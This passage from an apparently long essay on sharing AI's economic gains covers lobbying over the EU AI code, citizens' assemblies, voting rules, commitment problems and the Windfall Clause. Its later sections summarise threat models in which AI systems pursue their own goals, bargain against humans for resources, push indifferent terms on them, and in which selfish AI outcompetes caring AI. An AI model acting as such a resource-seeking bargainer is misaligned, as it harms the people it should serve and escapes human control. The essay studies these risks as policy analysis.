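| **Uses that infringe copyright** | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to limit infringing output | Companies must ban them in their terms of use |

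Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a change that follows a company's request isn't always a result of it. The experts may have thought some of the early measures were unworkable. Consulting developers closely was also reasonable, since they know the most about how their models work. Giving campaigners their own workshop only after the third draft is harder to defend. One participant said officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

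ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) quotes a letter in which members of the European Parliament raised a different objection, that the early drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that elected legislators had already agreed on. Companies that failed to get what they wanted in the law had a second chance when officials and experts filled in the details.

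The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some EU officials judged the code's success by how many big companies signed it. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign. By June, a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. Yet the AI Act would bind the companies whether they signed or not, and the Commission could adopt the code without their signatures. Officials had a strong fallback, but they weakened it by treating a refusal to sign as a failure.

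Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, but Meta still refused. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the code still leaves companies considerable discretion over how to comply. Doubts have also continued about whether the code matches the AI Act. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into one possible gap. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

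### Voluntary rules for AI-generated media

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, gives civil society a larger formal role. Most of its more than 120 partner organisations are civil society groups, and they pay no dues. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework for *synthetic media*, realistic images, video and audio that people make or alter with AI. It gives guidance on labelling this material, getting consent from the people it depicts, and telling responsible uses from harmful ones. The framework's supporters have included OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

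For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed ten policymakers and 13 people from organisations that had taken part in this framework or an earlier project on detecting deepfakes. Seven of the 13 worked in industry, three in civil society and three in the media. Several valued the framework as a quick way to find common ground and gather lessons for later laws, but doubted that it could make companies act. One industry participant said that voluntary commitments "are not effective at motivating action of any kind". A policymaker suggested that companies like the American standards agency because its guidelines are voluntary.

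Leibowicz led both projects and works for the partnership, and most people who disliked this way of working would never have joined. That makes the praise less convincing and the criticism more so. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it hadn't seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

The partnership also depends partly on companies' donations. One participant thought it was independent enough to be useful, but added that it was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". Civil society groups had good access to the companies and some influence over the guidance, but they couldn't make a company follow it. The framework also didn't try to share the money from synthetic media.

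### Who should speak for the public?

A public of millions can't negotiate directly, so somebody has to choose its representatives. Elected officials can turn an agreement into law. Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the final decisions in international talks about AI, even when companies and campaigners take part. But officials may care more about winning a data centre than about who benefits from it.

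Membership groups, such as trade unions and tenants' associations, represent only their members. Those members can replace the leaders, and some can also strike or boycott, which gives the group leverage. But these groups may neglect everyone else. A union of well-paid engineers, for example, could agree to terms that eliminate cleaners' jobs. Campaign groups without members are easier to include but harder to hold to account, because the people they claim to represent cannot dismiss them.

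An organiser can also choose members of the public at random, as courts choose juries. This works much better for a large group than for a small one. Suppose a tenth of a country's adults have jobs that AI threatens. If a negotiating body has five seats for randomly chosen people, there is a 59% chance that none of them will have such a job. An assembly of 100 would almost certainly include several people who do. Companies have less to offer the assembly's members, who don't need donors or votes, but these members also have no organisation behind them and nothing to withhold as leverage.

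These options can work together. An assembly could decide what the public most wants from a deal, a union and a consumer group could negotiate for it, and a parliament could approve or reject the result. That would take longer, and the parliament could still ignore the assembly.

### Does anyone have to act on an assembly's advice?

Companies and governments have asked randomly or representatively chosen groups about AI several times, usually without promising to follow their recommendations. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. It removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and used them to train a research model, and later used one of them to train a model it released. Meta's Community Forums have gathered opinions on AI from broadly representative groups in several countries, but Meta decides what to do with the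 answers. In 2024 Belgium's government invited 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI policy over several weekends. Belgian and European leaders received their recommendations but had no duty to adopt them.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such exercises by how much power over a decision an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The table applies this scale to a made-up rule on whether a chatbot may try to change its users' political opinions.

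| Level | What the public process does | Who decides on the chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company |
| 1 | Gives advice | The company, after hearing an assembly |
| 2 | Writes a complete rule | The assembly, unless the company uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto the rule |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly, if its rule is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically and makes a binding decision | A new assembly before each new model comes out |
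| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A permanent democratic system with checks and balances |

Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums both reached level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by saying in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, has reached level 4 on individual posts because its rulings bind the company. But its advice on broader policies is only at level 1, and Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

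The scale makes vague promises easier to check, but a high level on it doesn't guarantee much influence. A company could let an assembly make binding decisions about a chatbot's tone while keeping control of its price and safety tests. It could also set conditions that the public will never meet. Facebook promised to obey a vote on its policies if 30% of its users took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's proposals, which included ending such votes. The result would have been binding only if roughly 300 million people had voted, so Facebook went ahead with the proposals.

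Higher levels are not always better, either. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to the decision of a group that is unrepresentative, badly informed or easy to manipulate. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself and the public's trust in the result.

Advice can still have a large effect when politicians want to act on it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate change "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 outright and his government weakened others. Neither assembly could compel anyone. An AI company that expects to lose money from an assembly's advice has more reason to reject or weaken it, as the French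 government did, than to act on it.

### Money, information and the agenda

Weaker parties need their own experts to negotiate on equal terms. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, 20 public-interest groups could employ two each for €4 million a year, which is trivial compared with the revenue of the companies they would face. Deciding who should pay is harder. A company that funds a group directly can stop when the group becomes troublesome, so a safer option would be to charge all the companies a compulsory fee and have an independent body distribute the money. That body would then have power too, because its funding decisions would determine which groups could afford to take part.

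Weaker parties also need funding that lasts, because a group with a one-year grant can't credibly threaten to hold out for three years. Forests News' *Winning local support* notes that donors often fund land-use forums for much shorter periods than people need to build trust.

Expertise is of limited use if only the companies have the facts. Authors told Corporate Europe Observatory that they couldn't enforce their rights without a list of the works each company had used in training. A negotiating body could require companies to disclose such records, as well as safety tests, energy use and the expected effects on jobs. Publishing everything might reveal trade secrets or help someone attack a model, so experts under a duty of confidentiality could check the most sensitive records and report the important findings to the public's negotiators, who would have to trust the experts.

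The power to write drafts and choose topics can matter as much as a vote. In a legislature that can only accept or reject a proposal, the proposer can keep most of the gains. Participants in the EU's code process had to request speaking slots on some documents before seeing them. A fairer procedure might give companies, states and public representatives an equal number of items on each agenda and send every draft to all of them at the same time. The meetings would be longer, and some groups would waste their items on grievances that nobody else could resolve.

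### Separate majorities

Suppose a body that sets rules for AI has five companies, five states and five public representatives as members, and can pass a rule with a simple majority of eight. Five companies and three states can then pass a rule without any public representative's vote, so the public representatives might attend every meeting and never affect a decision.

The body could instead require at least three votes from each group, so that no rule would pass unless most of the public representatives supported it. But any three members of one group could then block a rule that the other 12 members wanted, whereas blocking a rule under simple majority voting would take eight votes. If the body required two-thirds of each group, as some multi-stakeholder initiatives do, a rule would need four of the five votes in each group, and any two members of a group could block it.

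Separate majorities also make the choice of public representatives more important. Companies would have to win over only three of the five, or only one if they had helped to choose two who were already sympathetic.

A veto mainly helps whoever prefers the status quo. If there are no safety rules yet, three companies can block them. If the law already forbids the release of untested models, three public representatives can stop the companies from loosening it. A body could limit the damage from deadlock by requiring separate majorities only for its most important decisions, such as spending public money or relaxing a safety rule. It could decide the rest by simple majority, though its members would then argue about which decisions were important.

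### What happens if the talks fail?

A threat to legislate if talks fail is more convincing when the law has already passed. Suppose a negotiated safety rule would cost companies 10 and benefit the public by 30. If no rule applies when talks fail, the companies save 10 by refusing to agree. Now suppose parliament has passed a blunter law that takes effect in a year unless there is an agreement. It would cost the companies 20 and benefit the public by 25. Compared with that law, the negotiated rule saves the companies 10 and benefits the public by 5 more.

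The example works because both sides prefer the negotiated rule to the law. If the law benefited the public by 35, the public's representatives would do better to let the talks fail. Parliament would also have to be willing to enforce a law it knew was clumsy. For disputes over money, a government could send both sides to arbitrators instead, as Australia can with news publishers and platforms. Either way, a public authority has to set the default before the talks start, and companies will lobby it to choose a mild one.

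### Checking promises and punishing breaches

The 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected some of the factories beforehand. Within weeks of the collapse, trade unions and clothing brands signed a legally enforceable agreement on factory safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. Unions could also take a brand to arbitration, and one brand paid $2.3 million to settle a case.

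Most multi-stakeholder initiatives have weaker powers. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that ten of the 45 initiatives in their survey couldn't punish a member. Expulsion, the usual last resort, works only if membership is worth having. An AI company expelled from a voluntary scheme might lose a little prestige but save the cost of complying. The threat would be stronger if governments bought AI only from members, or if users and workers could sue a company for breaking the agreement.

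Strong penalties discourage companies from joining, so a voluntary body may have to choose between a strict agreement with a few careful companies and a mild one that covers the whole industry. A legislature can avoid that choice within its own borders by making membership compulsory. Independent inspectors would also need access to models and data centres, and each additional inspector could leak a company's secrets.

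### Should fewer parties decide when time is short?

Some proposals for governing AI deliberately start with very few decision-makers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. All four lead writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. Only the United States and China would initially sit on the Executive Council that governed the agreement, though the council could add other members.

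The agreement would ban new AI training that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement could respond quickly if only a few parties had to approve changes. They expect AI training to become more efficient, so the limits might need to fall before a large conference could agree on new ones. The agreement would also need the consent of both the United States and China, which a vote by 190 other countries couldn't replace. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

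Secrecy is another reason to keep the council small. Inspectors would need to know where powerful chips are and how they are being used, and a leak becomes more likely as more governments receive that information.

Some of the burden would fall on people who have no part in the negotiations. A university in Nairobi that wanted to run 20 H100s for medical research would have to put them in a monitored facility, under limits that two foreign governments could change without giving Kenya a vote. Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions if necessary. The two leading governments could also agree on limits that protected their own companies' position. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal creates some risk of authoritarian power, but they consider that risk smaller than on the present course.

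A negotiation can include many people without taking very long. Hundreds of organisations took part in drafting the EU's code, which was published about ten months after drafting began and about ten weeks after its legal deadline. But the hurry made it harder for small groups to contribute, so a process can be fast and formally open and still favour the parties with the most staff.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Many people expect that only a crisis will create it, but the evidence from past agreements is mixed. The garment agreement supports this view, since brands had resisted binding safety rules before Rana Plaza collapsed. The ozone agreement fits less well, because a frightening measurement was enough to get countries to sign. They did so two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, before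 most people had noticed any harm. A disaster also doesn't guarantee a broad agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and countries are still arguing about how to share vaccines in the next pandemic.

A crisis can also make an agreement less inclusive, because the governments and companies that control the technology will want to act within days. Weaker parties have a better chance of influence if they settle the emergency procedure beforehand. For example, a council of two countries could stop a dangerous training run for 60 days, after which the order would lapse unless a majority of a much larger group renewed it. Countries outside the council would have no say in the first 60 days but could refuse to let the order become permanent. A determined developer might wait for the order to expire, but a longer order would give the council more time to act alone.

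## Would an agreement last if AI weakened the bargaining position of most people?

An agreement to share AI's gains helps weaker parties only if the stronger ones keep following it. Most people can bargain today because somebody needs their work, taxes or cooperation. If AI removed that need, AI's owners could stop paying the agreed share, and everyone else would have little to withhold in response.

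Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. With advanced AI, a government could get its revenue from AI companies' profits, replace many of its soldiers with machines and stop protests before they grew. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and ministries would replace people wherever AI did the job better, and those that held back would fall behind.

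The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil money has made many of them comfortable, but they can't vote their rulers out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that with AI, people might grow richer while losing influence, or they might struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

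### Why there is no political Coase theorem

If the Coase theorem worked in politics, a dictator who owned inefficient monopolies would open them to competition in return for part of the extra income. In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that such deals often fail. A court can make a company keep its contract, but it can't enforce a promise made by the people who control the courts and the army. The dictator could promise to leave new businesses alone and then seize them once they made money. He could make the promise believable by giving up power, but he would then have to trust the new rulers to pay him.

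This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later be able to gain by breaking its promise. Suppose the owners of AI and the rest of the public share an income of 100 a year. If talks collapsed today, the public would still get 45, because the owners need workers. In five years, AI will do most of the work, and the public would get only 10 without a deal. The owners promise to pay the public 45 a year forever. They keep the promise for five years, but from the sixth they can cut the payment to 11, and the public will still do better by accepting than by refusing. If they do cut it, the public will receive 390 over 20 years instead of the promised 900.

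The public should therefore use its current bargaining position to demand something the owners can't easily take back, such as shares, votes over how to tax AI profits, or a right that courts will enforce. It could accept a smaller annual payment in exchange for security. Shares that reliably paid 30 a year would bring in 600 over the same period.

The owners may want to bind themselves to an agreement too. Suppose AI would raise total income from 100 to 300 a year, but the public can still block it and keep its 45. If the owners could guarantee the public 60, they would keep 240, and both sides would gain. If they can't guarantee it, the public does better in the long run by blocking AI, which leaves the owners with 55.

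A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the general idea. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some could commit more easily than others. But political leaders face far larger temptations than players in a laboratory, and no outside experimenter enforces the rules for them.

The economist Holcombe emphasizes transaction costs more. Most people can't easily bargain over policy, so those who can make the deals without them. If that is the main problem, the personal AI agents that Krier proposes could help a lot. They would do less to prevent broken promises. Krier replies that public records of deals and automated audits of government would make breaking a promise politically damaging. But the state would still enforce the deals, so this would work only while officials fear how voters would react to a broken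 promise.

### Votes as a binding promise

Nineteenth-century elites may have faced the same problem. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led the rich people who controlled Western governments to give the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them. The poor could threaten the elite only in periods of unrest, so an elite that offered them money during a crisis could stop paying once it passed. With the vote, the poor could also set taxes in quiet years.

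Suppose a revolution would leave the poor 30 a year better off, and the most the elite can transfer is 40 a year. If the poor can threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, transfers will average up to 36, so they have no need to revolt. If they can threaten it in only one year out of ten, transfers will average at most 4. In that case, giving them votes that deliver 40 every year will prevent a revolution when temporary payments won't. Oddly, this means a poorly organised public is more likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead.

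Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Inequality fell partly because of redistribution and partly because more workers had become skilled. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed to the reforms. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, from the University of Exeter, adds that governments lacked the means to collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, so the elite may never have been able to offer large temporary transfers instead.

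If most people's leverage over AI's owners is also temporary, the model suggests they should ask for power over future decisions instead of a payment. But it assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that Latin American armies often staged coups to reduce redistribution. A British government that abolished working-class votes in 1900 would have faced strikes and perhaps mutinies. AI could remove those dangers for a future government.

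*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that shares just enough to prevent a revolt. In such a model, surveillance that made revolt hopeless would lead the elite to share less. The paper describes the welfare state as a way to commit to redistribution, but adds that it lasts only while people keep defending it politically.

### A model of bargaining between humans and AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the stronger party is AI itself. It focuses on humans bargaining with AI systems that pursue their own goals, and only briefly discusses bargaining among people. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and AI executives hope that humans and AI will always need each other, and that their relationship will therefore continue to benefit both.

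Mohseni's main point is that a bargain protects people only from ending up worse off than they would be without a deal, which may still leave them worse off than they were before AI. If a breakdown in relations would cost humans half of what they used to have, they might rationally accept a deal that left them 40% poorer.

In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans need only a fraction of the stock, *h*, to live as well as they did before AI. If resources become five times as productive, *h* is 20%. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. The last quantity, γ, is the damage humans could do to the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. An AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that leaves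 them better off than before AI only if

(1 − θ) + γ > h

The first term is the AI's dependence on humans. If the AI keeps 70% of its productivity without them, its dependence is 30%, which is more than the 20% humans need, so a good deal is possible. If it keeps 90%, humans must also be able to cut its output by more than 10%. If it keeps all of it, they must be able to cut its output by more than 20%. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a good deal, because an AI with enough bargaining power can push humans down to their fallback or to the minimum that keeps them working.

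Threats also lose value as AI becomes more productive. Suppose humans can do 20 units of damage to an AI that produces 1 unit from each 1% of the resources. The AI would give up as much as 20% of the resources to avoid the damage. If it later produces 10 units from each 1%, it would give up at most 2% to avoid the same damage.

When the condition fails, humans stay better off than before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI can always use more resources, then the more capable it becomes, the closer that care must be to complete devotion. Mohseni concludes that mutual need can't replace *alignment*, meaning AI that wants what humans want.

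Mohseni assumes, rather than proves mathematically, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that humans' power to impose costs shrinks relative to what AI can produce. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and their leverage could then last.

### From AI to the owners of AI

Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. The condition above applies fairly well here too. Owners who neither need nor fear other people have no selfish reason to share.

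The claim about near-complete devotion carries over much less well, because it depends on goals that no amount of resources can satisfy. A billionaire might barely notice giving up 2% of a fortune, and most owners have relatives, friends and reputations outside the industry. Owners also live under laws that other people helped write. But a company or an army in a race with rivals may have a use for every extra chip, even if its leaders are kind.

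Competition could also put those who share at a disadvantage. Mohseni shows that if caring AI systems leave a fifth of their resources to humans and others leave nothing, the selfish ones spread unless they expect to lose at least a fifth of their resources in penalties. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 40%. Companies that share their profits could likewise be outcompeted by rivals that don't, which is a reason to impose the same rule on all of them.

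In the model, if the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. In a numerical example, a small elite that controls the supply of computing power stays better off than before AI until AI is almost independent of humans, even if AI doesn't care about anyone. The rest of the population depends on AI caring about them to stay better off from a much earlier point. Average income could therefore rise while most people lost ground. For example, a chip company's shareholders might keep their leverage for years after its office workers had lost theirs.

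### What could preserve people's leverage?

People can vote without working, and pensioners receive large public payments in most rich democracies even though employers no longer need them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds similarly to fears of an AI oligarchy, arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway shows that a democracy can survive great resource wealth. It had universal suffrage more than 50 years before it found large amounts of oil, and its voters kept control of the money. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them, and pensioners have children who work, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

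Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to choose policies and write laws too complex for voters to follow. AI could also change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority approval and can pay to shape public opinion. As persuasion gets cheaper, these elites divide the public faster, though competition between elites can reverse this.

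People may also remain useful. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the supply of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for a world where it is profitable to divert the energy people need to computing. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, but estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as that share kept falling. Workers could therefore earn more and still have less leverage, because they would be producing a smaller part of what the owners want.

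Governments' finances give them a reason to act while workers still have bargaining power. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but increases the deficit, because income shifts from workers to owners, who pay less tax on it. The pressure is worse if foreigners own the new machines, as they might in most countries without leading AI companies. A finance minister who needs revenue may ally with people who want a share of the gains from AI, but that alliance could weaken once the government has secured its revenue from AI.

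Owners also need security. Data centres, power lines and factories are hard to protect from a hostile population, and owners would rather live in a peaceful country than behind walls. So far, human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, provide that protection. A government could preserve this check by requiring human consent for any use of force against civilians. Without such a rule, the people who command automated forces could need public consent much less.

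Finally, companies and states compete. Rivalry within the elite may have helped to extend the vote in the nineteenth century, when politicians brought new groups into politics to gain their support. An AI company that needs permission to build may likewise offer the public more than its rival. But Mohseni shows that competition among AI systems raises what humans get only up to the value of what they supply. Ten companies bidding for translators will pay them almost nothing if AI translates just as well. Rivals for votes or permits still have to win public support, as long as elections and planning laws determine who succeeds.

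### The Windfall Clause

Companies may accept limits more easily before they know which of them will become enormously rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) bases its proposal on this idea. A company that signed would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $1.5 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the last $300 billion, or $60 billion. The total is $70.8 billion, which is 4.7% of its profit and less than $9 for each person in the world. If its profit were $6 trillion, it would owe $971 billion, or about $118 per person.

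The clause costs little to sign because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. They estimate the expected cost at signing to be about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American law would allow the pledge, since courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they made it. Similarly, Facebook could legally give Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later proved to be worth more than $5 billion.

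They concede that taxation might be better overall. But a company can sign an agreement without waiting for a political majority. The money can also go to people in any country, while governments spend most of their tax revenue at home.

A company that became rich enough to owe the money would have a strong reason to avoid paying it. The company in the first example could cut its total bill from $70.8 billion to $12.6 billion by splitting into two equal companies, unless the clause treated them as one. In a 2020 critique, posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape. That figure is too high for these brackets. With world output of $120 trillion, the company would owe about $2 trillion and would have no financial reason to spend more than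 that on escaping, though even a tiny fraction of it would buy a formidable legal team.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a company breaks its promise. For example, if a court awarded only what the promise was worth at signing, the company could pay a few hundred million dollars to escape a debt of hundreds of billions.

### Who could undo each arrangement?

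| Arrangement | Who could undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pledge or contract** | The company | Break it and pay damages, or earn the profits through a firm that never signed |
| **Shares held in trust** | The company, the trustees or a legislature | Move the business to a new company, sell the shares or change the law |
| **Ordinary law** | A later legislature | Repeal it or stop funding its enforcement |
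| **Constitutional right** | A large majority, judges or a government that defies them | Amend it, interpret it narrowly or ignore it |
| **Treaty** | Any government whose participation is essential | Withdraw or stop complying |

OpenAI's caps on investors' returns show how a private commitment can end. The company adopted them when huge profits were a remote possibility and removed them once investors had begun to take that possibility seriously. OpenAI's nonprofit got something in return because two attorneys general could have sued. If no one outside the company had been able to enforce the commitment, the nonprofit might have received nothing.

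Shares held in trust are more secure than promised payments because the public already owns them, so someone would have to take them away rather than just fail to pay. The public stakes that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would work this way if they became law. The trust should also have a claim on any new company that takes over the business, and its trustees should answer to the beneficiaries. A legislature could still seize the shares, but that would be harder if millions of people held them in their own names and would notice the loss.

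Constitutional rights are harder to repeal than ordinary laws. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. These requirements also make it very hard to adopt a constitutional right to a share of AI's gains, or to correct one that turned out badly.

Treaties could help people abroad, who have no vote in the countries that can cut off their access to AI. But governments can usually leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

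Using several arrangements together is safer only if different people control them. If three arrangements each had a 30% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail less than 3% of the time. If one government could cancel all three, the risk might stay close to 30%. Mohseni similarly argues that laws meant to bind AI depend entirely on whoever enforces them. A court can protect a trust's shares only if it can make the police obey its orders.

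### Should the public settle early?

Parties that negotiate early can use leverage they may later lose, but they have to write the agreement before they know what AI will be worth or who will own it. In 1982, for example, governments set detailed terms for seabed mining, and they had to rewrite them 12 years later, before anyone had mined commercially.

Shares in today's AI companies may also be the wrong ones to hold because, as *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out, the companies that eventually displace people may not exist yet. The paper considers government transfers instead, and finds that if AI makes the economy large enough, even very wasteful redistribution could turn a 50% fall in household consumption into a 250% gain. But this requires a future government willing to tax the owners, so the commitment problem remains. A law that gave the public a fixed percentage of every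 large AI company, including new ones, would cover more of the risk than shares in today's leaders.

A percentage also deals with uncertainty about profits better than a fixed sum. Suppose AI profits could be either 100 or 2,000 a year. A fixed payment of 10 would be generous in the first case and tiny in the second, while a 5% share would pay 5 or 100. People who couldn't manage on 5 could ask for the larger of 10 and 5% of profits, though the owners would want something in return for guaranteeing the minimum.

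Waiting makes sense only if what the public learns is worth more than the share it loses. If it could get 20% now but only 10% in three years, the extra knowledge would have to make each percentage point twice as valuable to justify the delay. That seems unlikely, because the public could settle the percentage now and decide later how to spend the money.

Regular reviews would let the parties correct mistakes, but they would also give the owners a chance to renegotiate once the public was weaker. An agreement could therefore keep the old terms in force unless both sides accepted new ones. It could also require a vote of the beneficiaries before anyone reduced their share. These protections might keep a formula in place after it had become harmful, for example by discouraging useful investment. The public would then have a reason to renegotiate, because a smaller share of a growing industry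 could be worth more than a larger share of a shrinking one.
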